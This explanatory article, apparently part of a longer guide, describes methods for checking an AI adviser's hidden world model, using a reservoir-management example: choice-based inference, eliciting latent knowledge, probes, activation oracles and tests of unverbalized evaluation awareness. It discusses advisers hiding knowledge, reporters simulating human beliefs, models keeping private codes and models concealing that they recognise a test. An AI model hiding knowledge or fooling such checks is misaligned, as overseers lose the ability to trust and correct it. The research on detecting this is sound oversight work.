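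A separate experiment tested whether the models gave useful advice. The same AI player made a plan in each of 36 game worlds and revised it either alone or with advice from one of four models. The last column shows how many more points the player gained with advice than by revising alone. The other columns give each model's score as a percentage of the estimated best possible score.

| Adviser | Forecasting trends | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting effects of changes | Gain from advice |
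|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at forecasting trends, but the player did worse with its advice than without it. Li and colleagues conclude that useful advice depends more on inferring hidden facts and predicting effects than on forecasting trends. The table supports the claim about hidden facts better than the claim about predicting effects. Ranking the advisers by how much they helped the player gives the same order as ranking them by how well they inferred hidden facts, while Sol gave the most useful advice despite scoring lowest on predicting effects. With only four advisers, the matching order could be a coincidence, and the estimates of the gains are uncertain.

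In one game, the player thought a city would definitely be lost, when it was only at risk under certain conditions. Opus corrected this and advised spending the remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

The manager should therefore ask the adviser to forecast more than the inflow. For each release she is considering, she can ask what the reservoir's level will be at the end of the week and how high the river will be in the town. She can score only the forecasts for the release she makes, whereas the researchers could reload the game and play out both choices.

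## Work out the model implied by the adviser's choices

If an adviser recommends actions without stating probabilities, the manager can still estimate them, because each recommendation makes sense only under certain beliefs. Suppose she asks the adviser to recommend making room whenever the chance of a rise is above 30%, and in a warm dry week it recommends keeping the reservoir full. If it followed her rule, it puts the chance at 30% or less. She then lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% and 5%. If the advice changes only at 5%, the implied chance lies between 5% and 10%.

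An adviser's choices depend on its aims as well as its beliefs. An adviser that aims to sell hydroelectric power might recommend a full reservoir at every threshold, as if it believed a rise were impossible. A theorem by Leonard Savage shows how to infer both beliefs and aims from choices, but only if the choices obey strict rules of rationality. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that most current AI systems break these rules. The paper assumes only that the system is reasonably good at reaching whatever goal people give it. Under this assumption, an overseer who knows the goal and sees the choices can work out the model that connects them.

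### Ask about many weeks at once

The method uses either-or questions. The manager asks the adviser to plan for 20 warm dry weeks and to commit at the start to one of two goals. The goal "at most $k$" succeeds if the inflow rises in at most $k$ of those weeks, and "more than $k$" succeeds otherwise. She repeats the question with different values of $k$. An adviser that puts the chance of a rise at 10% a week should choose as follows:

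| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ rises, at 10% a week | Adviser's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | More than 0 |
| 1 | 39% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 68% | At most 2 |
| 3 | 87% | At most 3 |

The adviser switches at $k = 2$, and 2 out of 20 is 10%. An adviser that accounted for snow and put the chance at 80% would switch at $k = 16$. The weeks are imaginary, so the manager can ask all the questions in an afternoon.

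A switch at 2 fits any weekly chance between about 8% and 13%. If she halves the remaining range each time, she needs at most five questions to find the switch. Asking all twenty, from $k = 0$ to $k = 19$, also shows whether the adviser switches only once. If it switches more than once, no single probability explains its choices.

### How accurate the estimate is

Richens and colleagues study an *agent*, a system that acts to reach a goal. The manager can treat the adviser as an agent by counting its recommendations as actions. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability $P$. The agent sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

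Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps the agent must complete in order. The opening commitment is one step, and each warm dry week adds two more (reaching such a week and getting a particular outcome), so twenty weeks give a depth of 41. The *failure rate* $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 68% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 61% of the time.

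Their theorem covers any agent that stays within the failure rate $\delta$ on all goals up to depth $n$. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.08 at $n = 51$ (25 weeks) and about 0.04 at $n = 201$ (100 weeks), so quadrupling the number of weeks halves the bound.

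The proof relies on the point where the agent switches between the two goals. A perfect agent switches at the median number of rises. An imperfect one can switch a little early or late, but if it chose a goal much less likely to succeed, it would exceed its failure rate. Over $m$ weeks, the expected number of rises is $mP$, and by Chebyshev's inequality the switch is at most $\sqrt{mP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ away from $mP$. Dividing by $m$ and substituting $m = (n-1)/2$ gives the formula.

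Even a poor agent must have learned a good deal if it can reach very long goals. With $\delta = 0.9$, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but at $n = 2{,}001$ an overseer can still use its choices to estimate a probability of 0.8 to within 0.04. The theorem applies however the developers built or trained the agent, and the overseer needs no access to its internals.

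Rare events are harder to check. For an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the error at $n = 201$ and $\delta = 0.1$ can be over three times the probability. An adviser could therefore do well on all these goals and still treat the collapse of an upstream dam as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption.

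### Why choices about the next step reveal nothing

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, its choices put no limit on any of the probabilities, even if every choice is the best possible.

An optimal choice shows only which action is better, not how likely either is to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. For example, if two buses are equally punctual, a commuter's choice between them doesn't show how often they run late. Similarly, the snow melts however much water the manager releases, so no release is better than another at making the inflow rise next week.

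The either-or questions avoid this problem because the adviser has to weigh weeks with a rise against weeks without one. The 30% threshold also avoids it by giving the adviser a known number to compare with the chance of a rise.

### The method recovers what the adviser implies

The first theorem links the recovered model to the real environment only if the agent is competent there. The manager can't assume the adviser is competent, because that is what she wants to find out. In her basin, a rain-only adviser would choose "at most 2" when about 16 rises are likely, so it would almost never succeed.

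Richens and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require the agent to be competent. It assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones *according to its own model*. Asking the same questions then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. For the rain-only adviser, this gives 10%, which is the figure its model implies for the basin rather than the true one.

The manager can then compare the implied chance with her records. Suppose the inflow rose in eight of ten warm dry weeks from different years. The highest chance that fits a switch at 2 is 13%. Even at that chance, eight or more rises would occur in about one in 350,000 sets of ten such weeks.

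She can also compare the implied chance with what the adviser states:

| Stated chance of a rise | Switches at | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | The adviser's model leaves out snow |
| 10% | 16 | It uses snow in its plans but does not report it |
| 80% | 2 | It can repeat a fact about snow but does not plan with it |

These explanations are not certain. The adviser may have misunderstood the question, or it may be choosing "at most 2" on purpose to hide what it knows. It may also know about snow but plan badly, in which case overseers could learn more from its internal computations than from its choices. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that an agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

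### Agents that are uneven, random or partly blind

An adviser is unlikely to be good at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of imperfect agents must fail badly at some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests one link at a time, which in the manager's case could be the link from a warm dry week to a rise. This is nearly all the manager needs, because she can use the adviser in rainy weeks even if it is wrong about warm dry ones.

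Their questions also differ slightly, in that the agent chooses between exactly $r$ and exactly $r + 1$ occurrences. The manager might therefore ask the adviser to choose between exactly two rises and exactly three. When the failure rate $\delta$ is small, the answers locate the probability more precisely than answers to the original questions do. But certifying that the agent is right about a link requires comparing its probability with the true one, so the manager can certify the adviser's view of warm dry weeks only if she already has a good estimate from local outcomes.

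Language models can give different answers to the same question. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The manager would ask each question many times and take the more frequent choice as the answer. The table compares the three limits on the error for $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

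| Result | 20 weeks | 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Lu and colleagues (one link) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Cifuentes (random choices) | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For very long plans, the original limit becomes the tightest of the three. The limit for a single link never falls below 0.02 in this example, because part of it depends only on $\delta$ and $P$.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment, as the reservoir adviser does when it receives rain and temperature but not snow depth. Another result in the paper reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at, though that number still grows exponentially with depth.

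### Good directions from an impossible map

An adviser can also get each step right without having a coherent picture of the whole. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed how large this gap can be, using taxi routes in Manhattan. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated turn-by-turn directions between them, and trained neural networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random routes.

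Nearly every turn the networks predicted was possible. On trips that were not in the training data, the network trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then drew the street map that the directions implied, adding false streets only when the directions required them. The map for the network trained on random routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional mistakes could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

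They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network then had to find a route from the new position. The table shows how many trips still reached their destination by a valid route.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
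| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on random routes performed much better, probably because its training data covered many unusual places. Its implied map was still impossible, so an incoherent model doesn't cause failure on every task. An adviser trained on the records of well-run reservoirs may resemble the networks trained on shortest routes, because those records contain few cases in which someone made a mistake and had to recover.

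The manager can test the adviser with a similar detour. She takes its plan for the spring, supposes that a stuck gate held back half the planned release in the third week, and asks the adviser to continue the plan from there. She then checks whether the later water levels in the plan account for the water held back.

Vafa and colleagues also measured coherence directly. Two routes to the same corner, on the way to the same destination, should leave the same onward routes open, while routes to different corners should leave different ones open. The network trained on random routes was almost perfect at telling different positions apart, but scored only 0.50 out of 1 at treating identical positions alike. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for identical positions and no more than 0.35 for different ones. Similarly, the reservoir adviser should give the same advice after any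 two release histories that lead to the same water level, snow and weather.

Checking one step at a time can miss such faults. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, so a column fills up only after 1,000 moves in it. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it uses no information about the board.

### See how the adviser extends a few new cases

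The planetary-orbit study from 2025, in which a network predicted planets' paths well but produced nonsensical laws of force, introduced another test. Vafa and colleagues call it an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. The test has four steps:

1. Write down the model that the system may have learned, such as Newton's mechanics.
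2. Generate many small sets of examples that are consistent with that model.
3. Train a separate copy of the system on each set.
4. Check whether the copies treat new cases alike when the model says the cases are alike, and differently when it says they differ.

The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The researchers then trained copies of it on 100 small datasets in which the answers depended on the planets' masses, relative speeds and relative positions. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

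In Newton's law of gravity, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fitted the network's answers depended only on one mass. A comparison system given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

The same researchers found a likely explanation in the board game Othello. They trained a network to predict legal moves and then trained it further to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, but not enough to answer other questions about it.

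The manager can run a rough version in a conversation, by describing a few local weeks to the adviser instead of retraining it. She describes five warm dry weeks in April when the inflow rose, then asks it to forecast the inflow for other weeks. An adviser that accounts for snowmelt should forecast more rises while snow remains, but not in a warm dry week in September after the snow has gone. A rain-only adviser might raise its forecast for every dry week, including cold ones in January. The result depends on how she describes the weeks, so she should leave out the word "snow" at first.

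### Search for a case that breaks the model

An overseer can search for the cases most likely to make the adviser fail, rather than sampling ordinary ones. Balogh and Jelasity did this with chess, where a program can check every move against the rules, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each on records of human, computer or random games. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

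The researchers then made each network play Black against an attacker. The attacker made only legal moves, but always chose the one that made an illegal reply most likely. It forced illegal moves from all 24 networks and beat most of them in nearly every game.

Some networks were much easier to force into illegal moves when games began in an unusual way. The clearest example was a network trained on 16 million human games. After ten opening moves from its training data, the attacker forced an illegal move in nearly 40% of games. With random legal openings, this rose to 67% after 20 moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The network had apparently learned to stay in familiar positions without learning rules that held everywhere. Many of the other networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data.

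The attacker used the probability the network gave to each possible reply and a complete set of rules, both of which the manager may lack. She has no rulebook for inflow, but some answers are impossible in any basin. For example, the water stored at the end of the week must equal the water stored at the start plus what came in, minus what went out. She can have a program vary the weather, reservoir level and releases to search for cases where the adviser's figures break this rule. But the rain-only adviser could pass this test and the other consistency checks.

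### Whether the results apply to large advisers

The taxi, orbit and chess networks had between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on a single kind of sequence. A large general adviser has also been trained on textbooks about physics and snowmelt, so it may have learned things it could not have learned from the records of past inflow. Even among the small networks, more data helped, and the chess networks trained on larger collections were consistently harder to make fail. The failure rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how often a large adviser would fail.

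Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 at treating sets of clues alike when they allowed the same arrangements, and 0.56 at telling apart sets that allowed different ones. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are out of date, but they show that the problem was not confined to small networks trained on one task.

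Overseers can reuse these tests as long as they have something to compare the answers with. The researchers had the street map, Newton's law and the rules of chess, but the manager has only her records and the frameworks that she and others have thought of.

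## Read what the adviser represents internally

An adviser that knows about snowmelt but is trying to keep the reservoir full can leave snow out of its explanations, its forecasts and its answers to either-or questions. But to use that knowledge, it has to compute something from it. Researchers therefore look for unreported knowledge in a network's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. This requires access to the network, so the manager would need an adviser with public parameters, or a developer or outside auditor willing to run the tests for her.

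If an auditor finds signs of snowmelt in the activations, the adviser *represents* the melt. That representation *drives* the advice only if changing that part of the activations would change the forecast. Even then, there may be no snow melting in the mountains, so the auditor needs separate evidence for the representation, its effect on the advice, and the melt itself.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

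*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain why it is hard to get a network to report what it knows. An AI controls the vault, which holds a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the action series that produce good-looking video would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have worked out what happens to the diamond, even if the video doesn't show it.

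One could train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would supply the answers for simple cases they fully understand. But two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out.
- A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe.

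The direct translator and the human simulator differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. Training therefore does not clearly favour the direct translator. If people label even one case wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistake.

Suppose the reservoir adviser has worked out that melting snow will raise the inflow, and a manager who doesn't know about the snow trains a reporter for it:

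| Kind of week | Direct translator | Human simulator | Manager's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | Rise likely | Rise likely | Rise likely |
| Dry and cold | Rise unlikely | Rise unlikely | Rise unlikely |
| Dry and warm | Rise likely | Rise unlikely | Rise unlikely, or no label |

The manager can avoid this by waiting a week and labelling the case from her gauge. She can't do that for a fact that no instrument records, such as whether a crack is forming deep inside the dam.

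An honest reporter also has to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning this translation as the core difficulty. For example, a person thinks of a diamond as being in a vault or in a robber's bag, while the AI's model might record only what is at each point in space. The reporter would have to find the diamond among these points and convert its position into an answer.

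### Proposed remedies

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a solution through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a case where it would produce a human simulator. A single conceivable case is enough to reject the proposal, because they wanted a method that would work however capable AI systems became. Their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

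The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, though most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. The table lists some of the main ideas from the report and the contest.

| Remedy | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have people stage tampering and label it themselves | They know about tricks that would fool an observer | The reporter simulates a person who checks for every trick people can think of |
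| Have AI assistants teach people more | People can then label harder cases | The predictor may learn things that the assistants cannot explain at a reasonable cost |
| Prefer the simpler reporter | Looking up a fact may be simpler than simulating a person | The predictor's model may be so large that translating it is more complicated |
| Prefer the faster reporter | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be fast enough in the training cases |
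| Prefer reporters that need only early steps of the computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | What a person will believe may be settled even earlier |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in its answers |
| Penalise large changes in the answer after small changes in the activations | A person's belief flips suddenly once tampering becomes too quick to see | A small change in the activations may stand for a large change in the world |

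A robber might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the theft is still undecided, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore say "safe".

Christiano and colleagues found the preference for speed more promising than the ideas they had tried earlier. They could not rule out that some clever set of training cases would make the direct translator reliably faster.

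### How practical versions perform in 2026

Some methods try to get true answers from a language model without human labels for the hard cases. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, researchers train the model on easy cases with reliable labels and hope it will also answer the hard ones correctly. In *unsupervised elicitation*, they use no labels and look for a pattern with the properties truth should have. One such method gives the model each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and searches the activations for a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as whether a person named in the prompt would agree with the statement.

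Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches on Llama 3.1 models under three conditions that earlier tests had mostly avoided:

1. Another feature is more prominent than truth. For instance, the prompt mentions a character who agrees with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. Nearly all the training examples are of one kind, such as 99% harmless computer commands and 1% malicious ones.
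3. Some questions have no definite answer, such as political value judgements mixed in with mathematics problems.

No method did reliably well under any of these conditions. When the researchers tried to sort politicians' statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining the two approaches, or pooling several predictors found without labels, helped only partly.

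*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task that its label-free method could not solve. The researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. For the same reason, if an adviser had only ever linked inflow to rain, a label-free search of its internal representations would probably find rain.

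### Train a probe for one fact

A *linear probe* needs labels but is simple and cheap. An auditor could build one for snowmelt in four steps:

1. Collect descriptions of weeks on well-studied rivers, half with melting snow and half without.
2. Run the adviser on each description and record its activations at one layer of the network and one position in the text.
3. Find the weights that best separate the two groups.
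4. Test the probe on rivers that were not used to choose the weights.

The probe multiplies each activation $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b)}}$$

If a probe reads two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum is (1.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5, which the probe converts to an 82% chance of snowmelt. Real networks have thousands of activations at each position.

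The probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the melt. If all the weeks with melting snow are warm and all the others are cold, it may detect warmth. The auditor should therefore include warm weeks on rivers without snow.

Even a good probe may stop working in a new setting. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then judge with a single "yes" or "no" whether each program was correct. The researchers ran the programs on tests to check each verdict, and trained probes to predict whether the verdict was right from the model's activations at the moment it was given. They then applied the probes to another programming language.

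For the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. It fell from 0.70 to 0.48 when the programming tasks changed from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries. The practical tasks were harder to predict in any case, but a probe trained on them reached 0.64.

After a change of language, the methods could still mostly recognise problems on which the model often misjudged programs. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on different programs for the same problem, the AUROC was only about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder's trained methods. Similarly, the manager might learn from a probe that warm dry weeks are risky, but not which forecasts for those weeks are wrong.

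Further training can also make a probe useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps, although the networks still contained the information. An adjustment calculated from activations before and after training restored the probes in all nine cases. An auditor should therefore repeat the checks whenever the developer updates the adviser.

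### Change the activations and watch the answer

A probe shows that someone can read a fact from the activations, but the adviser may not use it. To find out, researchers copy part of the activations from one input into another and let the network finish its computation. Campos and colleagues call the input that receives the copy the *base* and the other one the *source*. They compute

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

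In this study, $R$ contains six directions in the space of activations. Multiplying by $RR^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them, so everything else in the base stays the same. The researchers searched for directions that made the model give the source's verdict on the base program.

For the reservoir, the base could be a dry week on a river without snow, and the source a dry week with melting snow. If copying the part that represents snowmelt from the source into the base raises the forecast from 10% to 80%, that is evidence, though not proof, that the adviser can use snowmelt in its forecasts. The copied part may be acting through connections the network does not normally use.

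For Qwen3-Coder, a probe limited to the six directions survived the change of language better than the ordinary probe:

| Signal used to predict whether the verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to its verdict | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
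| Probe on the six directions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

This advantage did not carry over to gpt-oss-20b. In some of its layers, copying the six directions produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of attempts, so they clearly controlled the verdict. But a probe that used these directions to predict whether the verdict was right scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than a probe on random directions.

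### Ask an activation oracle

A probe answers one question that the auditor chose in advance. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how it works:

1. The model under inspection reads a prompt, and the auditor records its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens (words or parts of words).
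2. The oracle receives a separate prompt with ten placeholders and a question, such as "What is the secret word?"
3. At each placeholder, the auditor adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own, after rescaling them to the same overall size.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The oracle does not receive the text that the other model processed. It is usually a copy of that model with added parameters, trained on about a million examples that pair activations with a desired output.

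Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle's confidence shows when it is right. They used models trained to give hints about one of 20 secret words without ever writing the word itself, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. Four oracles each answered 6,000 questions, and the researchers compared how well different measures of confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

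| How the oracle answers | Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own words | Oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| In its own words | Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| From a list of the 20 words | Probability of the chosen word | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

Guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time. The oracles' stated confidence was useless, since one wrote "100" almost every time and another gave a higher number on average when it was wrong. With the list, the more confident half of each oracle's answers was at least 90% correct.

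The auditor should therefore have the oracle choose between rain, snowmelt, releases from upstream dams and groundwater, and read the probability of each choice. This is better than asking "What is the adviser thinking about?" and then asking how sure the oracle is. But in the experiment the correct word was always on the list. If nobody thinks to list snowmelt, the auditor has to let the oracle answer freely and check whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

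An oracle can also answer by reconstructing the text the other model has just read, a problem Torrielli and colleagues cite from a 2026 study by Jakkli and colleagues. If the prompt mentions snow, the oracle may answer "snow" only because that word was in the prompt. The auditor should leave the word out of the prompt, as the manager did when she described a few local weeks to the adviser.

### An oracle can learn to leave something out

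*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that training an oracle on a particular adviser's activations made it worse at reading that adviser. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the exact hidden word. It covers copies that were trained to give helpful clues, with no other material mixed into their training.

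| Oracle trained on | Hidden word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still read the missing word from the oracle's own activations, but the later stages of the oracle's computation suppressed it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because a word present in every training example does not help it tell the examples apart. All the oracles were worse at reading copies trained to refuse questions about their word, and the differences were smaller for those copies.

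An oracle trained only on an adviser for snow-fed rivers might therefore leave snow out of its output, even when the adviser is using information about snow. The auditor should also use an oracle trained on a more general model, and test both on cases where the adviser is known to be using that information. Bersia and Gaintseva report that their probes identified the hidden word in the copies almost perfectly, even during unrelated conversations, but caution that the probes may partly have been detecting which copy they were reading.

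### Describe an activation and rebuild it

A *natural-language autoencoder* uses two models to describe an activation without needing a question about it. The *verbaliser* turns the activation into a written description, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Developers train the pair together, without labels, to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. A close match suggests that the description contained the important information.

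But the match tests the whole description, so it doesn't show whether each claim in it is right. Dingeto tested claims one at a time by changing each to a false alternative and rebuilding the activation from the changed description. For example, an auditor might change "snow is melting above the reservoir" to "rain is falling above the reservoir". If the new activation matches the original just as well, the match is no evidence that the snow claim is right.

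Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims by a published verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, yet only about 2% of the claims made a noticeable difference. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a check the method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but removing their content words ruined the match, so the score seems to depend on the general subject rather than on particular facts.

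A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together can also develop a private code, like two colleagues who agree that "the milk is finished" means "the boss is here". Dingeto trained small pairs on artificial stories and market scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser made some false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor trained separately relied on them far less. The Alignment Research Center had already raised the same objection to rewarding answers that help a second AI.

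Dingeto proposes training the model under inspection so that probes can read chosen facts from it. This worked in Pythia-160M, a small language model, with little loss of general performance. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to make lies score well, a probe on the model's activations still distinguished lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without the training. The developer has to choose the facts beforehand, so the method doesn't help if nobody anticipated the relevant feature of the new context, such as snow.

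### Does the model think it is being tested?

Models can misjudge whether they are being tested or used for real, as in the July 2026 incidents. This aspect of the deployment context is also a good test case for these tools, because the experimenter knows the right answer.

What a model mentions is a poor guide to what it has recognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

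Donnelly and colleagues wanted to find out whether tools could detect that a model recognizes a test when it doesn't say so. To check the tools' results, they needed a model that signaled this recognition in some other way. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its written reasoning, which left the symbol as a label for whether the model believed it was being tested.

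The researchers also pushed the activations along a direction that separates prompts about tests from prompts about real use. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Prompts | Really a test? | No push | Pushed towards "test" | Pushed towards "real use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Yes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Yes | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
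| Conversations with real users (WildChat) | No | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

The pushes changed how often the symbol appeared, so this direction can affect the model's behaviour. But the model's apparent beliefs were often false. It treated most of the harmful requests as real and some real conversations as tests. When it was told in its instructions that it was being tested, it used the symbol in 94% of its answers to the harmful requests, so it was able to use the symbol on those requests. The label for the real conversations is less certain, because some users may have been testing the model.

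Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used probes, oracles and the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words an activation makes more likely in later output. They built these tools on the original model so that the tools could not learn what the symbol meant. The median in the table covers four sets of prompts.

| Tool | Median AUROC | Real conversations only |
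|---|---|---|
| Best of ten probes | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Best reading from the Jacobian lens | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Best reading from an activation oracle | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Even these figures overstate how well the tools work, because they are the best of many attempts. On one set of prompts, the opening word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a tool could score well there without detecting a belief. On another set, all three tools performed close to chance. The direction that had steered the model had a median AUROC of 0.49 when the researchers used it as a probe. As with gpt-oss, knowing how to change an answer did not help them read the internal state behind it.

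The study covers one model, which relied mainly on obvious signs of a test, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model sometimes recognised a test without adding the symbol, the tools may be somewhat more accurate than the results suggest. But an auditor can't yet rely on any of them to reveal what an adviser believes about its setting.

### Look for the missing snow

If the adviser isn't hiding anything, the manager needs only her earlier test, in which she added deep snow to the description of a warm dry week. The tools become useful when she suspects that the adviser takes snow into account but keeps it out of its answers.

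The auditor first has to show that his tools, a probe and an oracle, can detect when this adviser represents snowmelt. He describes to it several mountain rivers plainly fed by melting snow, without using the word "snow", and checks that both tools detect the melt. He then runs them on the manager's warm dry weeks and pushes the adviser's activations towards melt to see whether the forecast rises.

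| Melt found in her warm dry weeks? | Does pushing towards melt raise the forecast? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The adviser can use melt in its forecasts |
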